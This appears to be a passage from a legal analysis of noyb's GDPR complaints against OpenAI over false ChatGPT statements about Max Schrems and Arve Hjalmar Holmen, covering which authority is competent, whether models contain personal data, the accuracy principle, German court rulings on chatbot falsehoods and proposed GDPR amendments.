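The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company creates its main or single EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority there, and competence is not fixed until there is a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the issue arises "mainly" with those. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the nature of each breach before deciding which authority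 was competent, and one case could be split between two authorities.

The judgment is discouraging for noyb but does not address its main argument. The judge treated OpenAI Ireland as the company's single establishment, relying on the DPC's recognition of it on 15 February 2024, and did not consider who decides how the models work. Neither side had a reason to raise that question, since the Garante had already accepted the DPC as lead authority. An Italian first-instance judgment does not bind Datatilsynet or the DPC.

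The court's reasons became public on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land. A week later, in *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) criticised those reasons. They argued that the court had shown how Italy lost competence but not how Ireland could have gained it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. Some conduct might then fall under no authority's competence. They give the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. Under the court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened one a month before the first fine, all those authorities would lose their pending cases. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide the question.

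This is a serious objection to the judgment, but it would help noyb very little. Christakis and Monga want competence to depend on whether a breach is over or continuing, and the Garante classed inaccurate output as continuing. The DPC would therefore handle the accuracy claims under either approach. Holmen also received his answer in August 2024, six months after the DPC became the lead authority. Only Schrems's access claim might fall into the gap Christakis and Monga describe, because OpenAI sent its first, incomplete reply on 7 February 2024, eight days before the change. Even then, noyb can argue that the breach continues until the reply is complete.

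The annulment left no final decision by any European authority on the launch of ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that an official from another country said shortly after the Italian fine that their country's decision on OpenAI was ready. That decision had not appeared by March 2026. The Garante could still appeal the annulment then, but was waiting for the court's reasons.

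### How the DPC closed a Dutch access complaint

In the meantime, the DPC had dealt with a complaint that resembles half of Schrems's. In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained in October to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to the DPC in April 2024. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes the rest of the case.

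Irish law requires the DPC to consider first whether the parties are likely to reach a settlement. It thought so here, and wrote to OpenAI in September 2024. OpenAI sent the complainant a copy of the personal data it held and some general information about training. The complainant was still dissatisfied, and on 4 November OpenAI explained what it could and could not search for:

- It does not link its training text to particular identities, and has no index, like a search engine's, for finding everything about a person.
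- It can search the text for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other passages about the same person.
- It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

OpenAI also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The DPC gave the complainant a deadline to say if this was not enough. It received no reply, deemed the complaint withdrawn, and closed the file on 9 May 2025, nineteen months after the original complaint. It did not decide whether OpenAI's answer satisfied the right of access.

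OpenAI's explanation shows that the company can search its training text for at least some things, which is useful for noyb's cases. A search for an email address reveals little about someone who rarely publishes it, but a search for "Arve Hjalmar Holmen", an unusual combination of three names, would be considerably more informative. If it found pages that mention Trondheim and three sons, Holmen's suspicion would look much stronger. If it found nothing, his earlier messages or chance would be the more likely source. Schrems's name appears in thousands of articles, so OpenAI would have to search for it near a birth date.

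The Dutch case also bears on Christakis and Monga's doubt. The DPC handled it with OpenAI Ireland as the respondent, although the request and the complaint both predate February 2024. The case is only a modest precedent, because nobody contests the DPC's competence in a settlement and OpenAI's failure to provide the data was arguably still continuing. noyb's complaints are unlikely to end the same way, since the DSB's attempt at conciliation did not end Schrems's case and noyb is very unlikely to let a deadline pass without responding.

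### The cases in late 2026

Neither case had produced a decision by autumn 2026. noyb's table of its AI cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the Austrian case as pending in late October, and its page on the Norwegian case listed that one as pending in late November. In October, Meyerdierks and Jansen wrote in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the DPC was handling Holmen's complaint. noyb's logs contain no entry for either case after the DPC took it over.

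The GDPR sets no deadline for a final decision in such cases. The EU has now adopted one in Regulation 2025/2518 on the enforcement of the GDPR, which gives authorities 15 months for a normal cross-border investigation and 12 for a simpler one (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025), it applies only from 2 April 2027. Matheson, another Irish firm, adds that it covers only cases opened or lodged after that date, so it will not apply to noyb's two complaints, even if they are still pending then. If a 15-month limit had run from the day each case is known to have been with the DPC, it would have expired in April 2026 for Schrems and at the end of September for Holmen, unless the DPC had obtained an extension.

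## The argument over accuracy rights for model outputs, 2024 to 2026

While the two complaints were pending in Dublin, regulators, lawyers and courts argued about the questions that the DPC will have to answer. Some of these questions are about whether the accuracy principle covers ChatGPT's answers at all, and the rest are about how much OpenAI must do when an answer is false.

### Whether an invented statement is personal data

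noyb assumed in both complaints that a false sentence about a named man is personal data about him. In October 2026 Meyerdierks and Jansen, who work for a German law firm and for Volkswagen, questioned that assumption. A hallucination, they pointed out, is new content and not a copy of a mistake in the training text. They asked whether every such statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and answered that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

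The distinction handles some cases well. If a user asks for a comic story in which Max Schrems becomes head of Facebook, hardly anyone would expect OpenAI to correct it. But the leading precedent makes it hard to build this distinction into the definition of personal data. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, asked to see his failed exam script, and the DPC's predecessor told him it was not personal data. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *Nowak* (2017), holding that "any information" includes opinions as well as facts if its content, purpose or effect links it to a person. On that reading, the comic story is probably personal data too. It is simpler to say that the story isn't inaccurate, because nobody presents it as fact.

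Either approach leads to the same result in both complaints. Schrems asked for his date of birth and Holmen asked who he was, and ChatGPT answered both as if reporting facts. Meyerdierks and Jansen themselves write that the murder story identified Holmen through his full name and details that resembled his life.

The accuracy argument also does not depend on whether OpenAI collected anything about Holmen. Pesch (2025) notes that a model can produce false information about people who are not in its training data, for example when a user's prompt is about them, and concludes that false statements about people in a model's output conflict with the accuracy principle.

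### Whether the data are in the model or only in its answers

noyb's objection to output filters, that they hide false data from users while the model still contains them, only makes sense if a model can contain personal data.

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model does not store personal data. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the numbers that relate these tokens to each other. The model captures that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German and not about anyone called Mia Müller. In the authority's view, tokens and the relations between them do not point to a particular person or to something that belongs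 to one, unlike the items in which the Court of Justice had found personal data, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam scripts.

Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the authority doubted that such attacks count as a reasonable means of identifying someone. It noted that they take expertise and money, require the original training text for comparison, and may be illegal in Germany.

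This argument is convincing for single fragments but much less so for whole sentences. A model that reliably gives a famous person's correct birthday has stored that information somewhere, and a user can retrieve it by asking a question, without any attack.

The EDPB took that view five months later, after the DPC asked it for a common position. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data from the training text may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though the model holds no separate records. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the training text, or obtain it through ordinary queries, even by accident. Authorities must assess this model by model. The EDPB added that the data may be "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred)".

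*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, had taken a middle position. It proposed that whether a model contains personal data should be judged from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and those who can see the answers. The EDPB expects authorities to take "utmost account" of its opinion, so the DPC is unlikely to follow Hamburg or VISCHER where they conflict with it.

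The two official positions lead to different remedies:

| | Hamburg authority | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in the weights | None | Possible, depending on the model |
| What people can have corrected or erased | Inputs and outputs | Also data that the model retains |
| Effect of unlawful training | None on later use of the model | May make later use unlawful, and may lead to an order to retrain or erase the model |

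On Hamburg's view, an output filter that reliably stopped the false statements about Schrems and Holmen would give them everything the law entitles them to. The EDPB's view helps noyb more, but less than it may seem, because while ChatGPT's model certainly retains information about Schrems, it is far less clear that it retains the false date. A model gives some probability to every possible date, including the right one. If that counted as retaining a date, every model would contain every possible birthday for everyone, and nobody could comply with an order to erase one. A regulator would need a more practical test, such as whether the model keeps giving the same false date when different users ask.

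Retraining is harder still to justify. The EDPB's opinion says that when a company has trained a model unlawfully, an authority may impose a fine or a temporary restriction, or order the company to erase part of the training data or, if that is impossible, all of it or the model itself. In choosing a measure, the authority may consider factors such as the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. One wrong birthday would hardly justify retraining on those criteria. The murder story is far graver, but ChatGPT had stopped producing it before noyb complained. The opinion also concerns models trained without a legal basis and does not analyse the accuracy principle, so noyb can apply its reasoning only by analogy.

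### What accuracy means for a system that predicts words

The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, in which the national authorities coordinated their investigations, made the most direct official statement on accuracy. Its report appeared on 23 May 2024, the day the DSB attempted conciliation in Schrems's case. The taskforce wrote that users are likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as factually accurate, "including information relating to individuals, regardless of their actual accuracy", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

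OpenAI relies heavily on warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. William Fry reported that the taskforce wanted users warned plainly that an answer may be made up, but considered such warnings insufficient to satisfy the accuracy principle. noyb argued the same in Holmen's case. The reasoning is sound, because a general warning appears beside true and false statements alike and doesn't help readers tell them apart. It may make readers more careful, but it does not correct the false statement about Holmen.

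The taskforce also addressed OpenAI's claim that it could not correct individual facts. It wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. A month earlier, noyb had told the DSB something similar. The taskforce's findings were preliminary and not a ruling, and Hummel, reporting for Reuters, wrote that they represented a "common denominator" among the authorities. They concern the period before February 2024, which covers Schrems's requests but not the answer about Holmen.

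OpenAI's best counter-argument is that accuracy depends on purpose. The taskforce gave this some support by acknowledging, in William Fry's summary, that the purpose of the processing was to train the model and not to provide accurate information. *Nowak* supports it too. The Court held that a candidate's wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because an exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew, and the errors show that. OpenAI could similarly argue that ChatGPT is meant to produce plausible text and that a plausible but false sentence serves this purpose.

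The UK's Information Commissioner's Office developed the purpose-based view in a 2024 consultation on generative AI. British data protection law uses the same wording on accuracy as the GDPR. Under this view, a tool that helps game designers invent storylines may not need accurate outputs, but one that summarises customers' complaints does. The regulator also expected developers to tell users how reliable a model is and to consider how people use it.

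That last point counts against OpenAI, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a person's date of birth wants the correct date, and OpenAI has added web search to ChatGPT so that it can answer such questions better. Training a model is also a separate step from answering a question with it, so the purpose of training can't determine how accurate the answers must be. The purpose-based view protects the comic story about Schrems, but it does little to defend a wrong date of birth for him.

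In its general guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office tells organisations to mark statistical inferences about people as informed guesses so that nobody mistakes them for facts. This suggests a way for a system based on probabilities to comply with accuracy rules. If ChatGPT had answered that it did not know Schrems's birthday and could only guess, the answer would have been true. Such a label would also show which statements are guesses, which a standing disclaimer does not.

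### Reasonable steps and free expression

Even if an answer is inaccurate, the accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps. What counts as reasonable changes once someone reports an error, because OpenAI then knows that a particular statement about a particular person is false. Before a report, it can do little except reduce errors in general, and the taskforce's remark about impossibility can hardly mean that every false sentence is a breach.

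Schrems had reported that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for him, and the error did him little harm. Such a slight harm justifies only a modest effort to fix it, but withholding the date would have taken no more than that if a narrow filter was feasible. A regulator could well find a breach and still think a reprimand is enough.

Holmen's case depends more on what OpenAI should have done in advance. The general danger was known, even if nobody could have predicted this particular story. More than a year earlier, ChatGPT had wrongly named the Australian mayor Brian Hood among people convicted of bribery. It seems reasonable to expect OpenAI to have trained its model not to accuse private individuals of serious crimes without a source. The DPC can ask whether OpenAI had tried this by August 2024 and how well it worked. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, OpenAI must be able to demonstrate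 compliance.

Free expression could limit these duties. Article 85 requires each country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and information, and Ireland has adopted a broad exemption. Section 43 of its Data Protection Act 2018 exempts processing for the purpose of free expression from the accuracy principle and from people's rights over their data, where complying would be incompatible with that purpose. The exemption isn't confined to journalists, so OpenAI could invoke it on behalf of users who want information about public figures. It made essentially the same argument when it told Schrems that blocking everything about him would harm the public.

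The Court of Justice has made this argument hard to use for false statements. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people in the investment business had asked Google to remove links to articles that they said were untrue. The Court held that the public's right to information cannot outweigh a person's rights if more than a minor part of the content is manifestly inaccurate. That reasoning transfers fairly easily from search links to chatbot answers. It leaves OpenAI almost no room to use the argument against Holmen's complaint, because the answer about him centred on a crime that never happened. It helps Schrems less, since a wrong birthday is only a minor part of a biography.

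### Court rulings on false answers

German courts have ruled on false AI statements much faster than the data protection authorities. On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued an interim injunction against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (LG Hamburg, 2025). Its chatbot Grok had posted on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied this, and xAI offered no evidence for it. The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. It reasoned that users would take the post as a statement of fact, particularly because Grok describes its statements as fact-based, and that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account.

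A regional court in Munich reached a similar result on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The companies said that Google's AI had confused them with unrelated firms. According to the judgment's editorial headnotes, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google was directly liable and could not use the protections EU law gives search engines and hosting services. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, noted that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it stands.

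Both rulings rested on the German right of personality rather than data protection law. LG Hamburg applied the right itself, which covers much of what defamation law covers elsewhere, and LG München I applied the version that protects companies. The GDPR would not have helped these claimants, since it protects only living people. The rulings therefore do not decide noyb's cases, but the courts rejected two defences that OpenAI might try there: that readers do not take a chatbot's statements as fact, and that the company is not responsible for them.

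A third ruling is closer to Holmen's case. In late August 2026 a colleague told a senior hospital doctor in Germany what Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like form of search, produced for a search combining his name with the German word for suspension from work. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) recounts the case. According to the AI's answer, the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. None of this was true. The AI had apparently attached another former employee's story to his name, although the newspaper articles it linked to did not mention him. The regional court in Aachen issued an interim injunction within about six weeks. It is unclear whether the doctor relied on the GDPR as well as on his right of personality.

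The Aachen case weakens OpenAI's suggestion that web search has dealt with Holmen's problem. Search makes a model less likely to invent a crime, but it also supplies real crimes that the model can attach to the wrong person. More encouragingly, Google's summaries changed in the Munich case after the publishers complained, and later versions included an express warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company of a similar kind. The judgment does not record how that change came about, but it shows that an AI search product can display a specific correction and keep the rest of the answer, which OpenAI told Schrems it could not do.

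A court injunction is the quicker remedy for a person in Holmen's position, but it suits a statement that other people can see, and nobody has alleged that anyone else saw ChatGPT's statement about him. A data protection authority can also examine how OpenAI prevents such errors in general.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The law may change before the DPC decides. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The most relevant amendment, a new Article 88c, would confirm that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of their legitimate interests. Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's grounds for processing data without consent, and it normally requires the company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned.

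There is a reasonable case for putting a rule in the GDPR itself, because it would give companies a more predictable answer across Europe. The EDPB had already accepted that developing a conversational agent can be a legitimate interest, but it left each authority to weigh the interests case by case. When the DPC asked for the EDPB's opinion, it reported that the national authorities had no harmonised position. The Commission's text also kept the weighing of interests and added safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

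noyb's main objection is to what the EU governments have made of the proposal since. According to noyb's *AI*, a statement of 21 September 2026, a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council would make the use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. It would cover people who have never used an AI product, and things they wrote online decades ago. Schrems called this "digital expropriation". noyb also complained that the Commission had used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights, and argued that the change would mostly benefit American and Chinese companies, which have more data and capital than European ones.

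These are serious objections to the proposed rules on training, but the Commission's Article 88c would not remove the right to accurate data. The article concerns the legal basis for processing, and the accuracy principle applies whatever the legal basis is. It would affect cases like these indirectly, by making it harder for people to demand erasure on the ground that OpenAI had trained on their data unlawfully, and by giving authorities less reason to order a company to retrain or delete a model.

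The Commission's proposal would also let controllers refuse an access request if the person is abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Schrems asked for his data to find out where a false birthday came from, which is clearly a data protection purpose, but a company might still use the new wording to challenge requests made to prepare a complaint.

If the unconditional right to object survives, it could even help someone like Holmen, who would no longer have to show that an answer was false before asking OpenAI to stop using his data. OpenAI would still have to find his data in the training text and keep his name out of the answers, using the same imperfect tools it has now.
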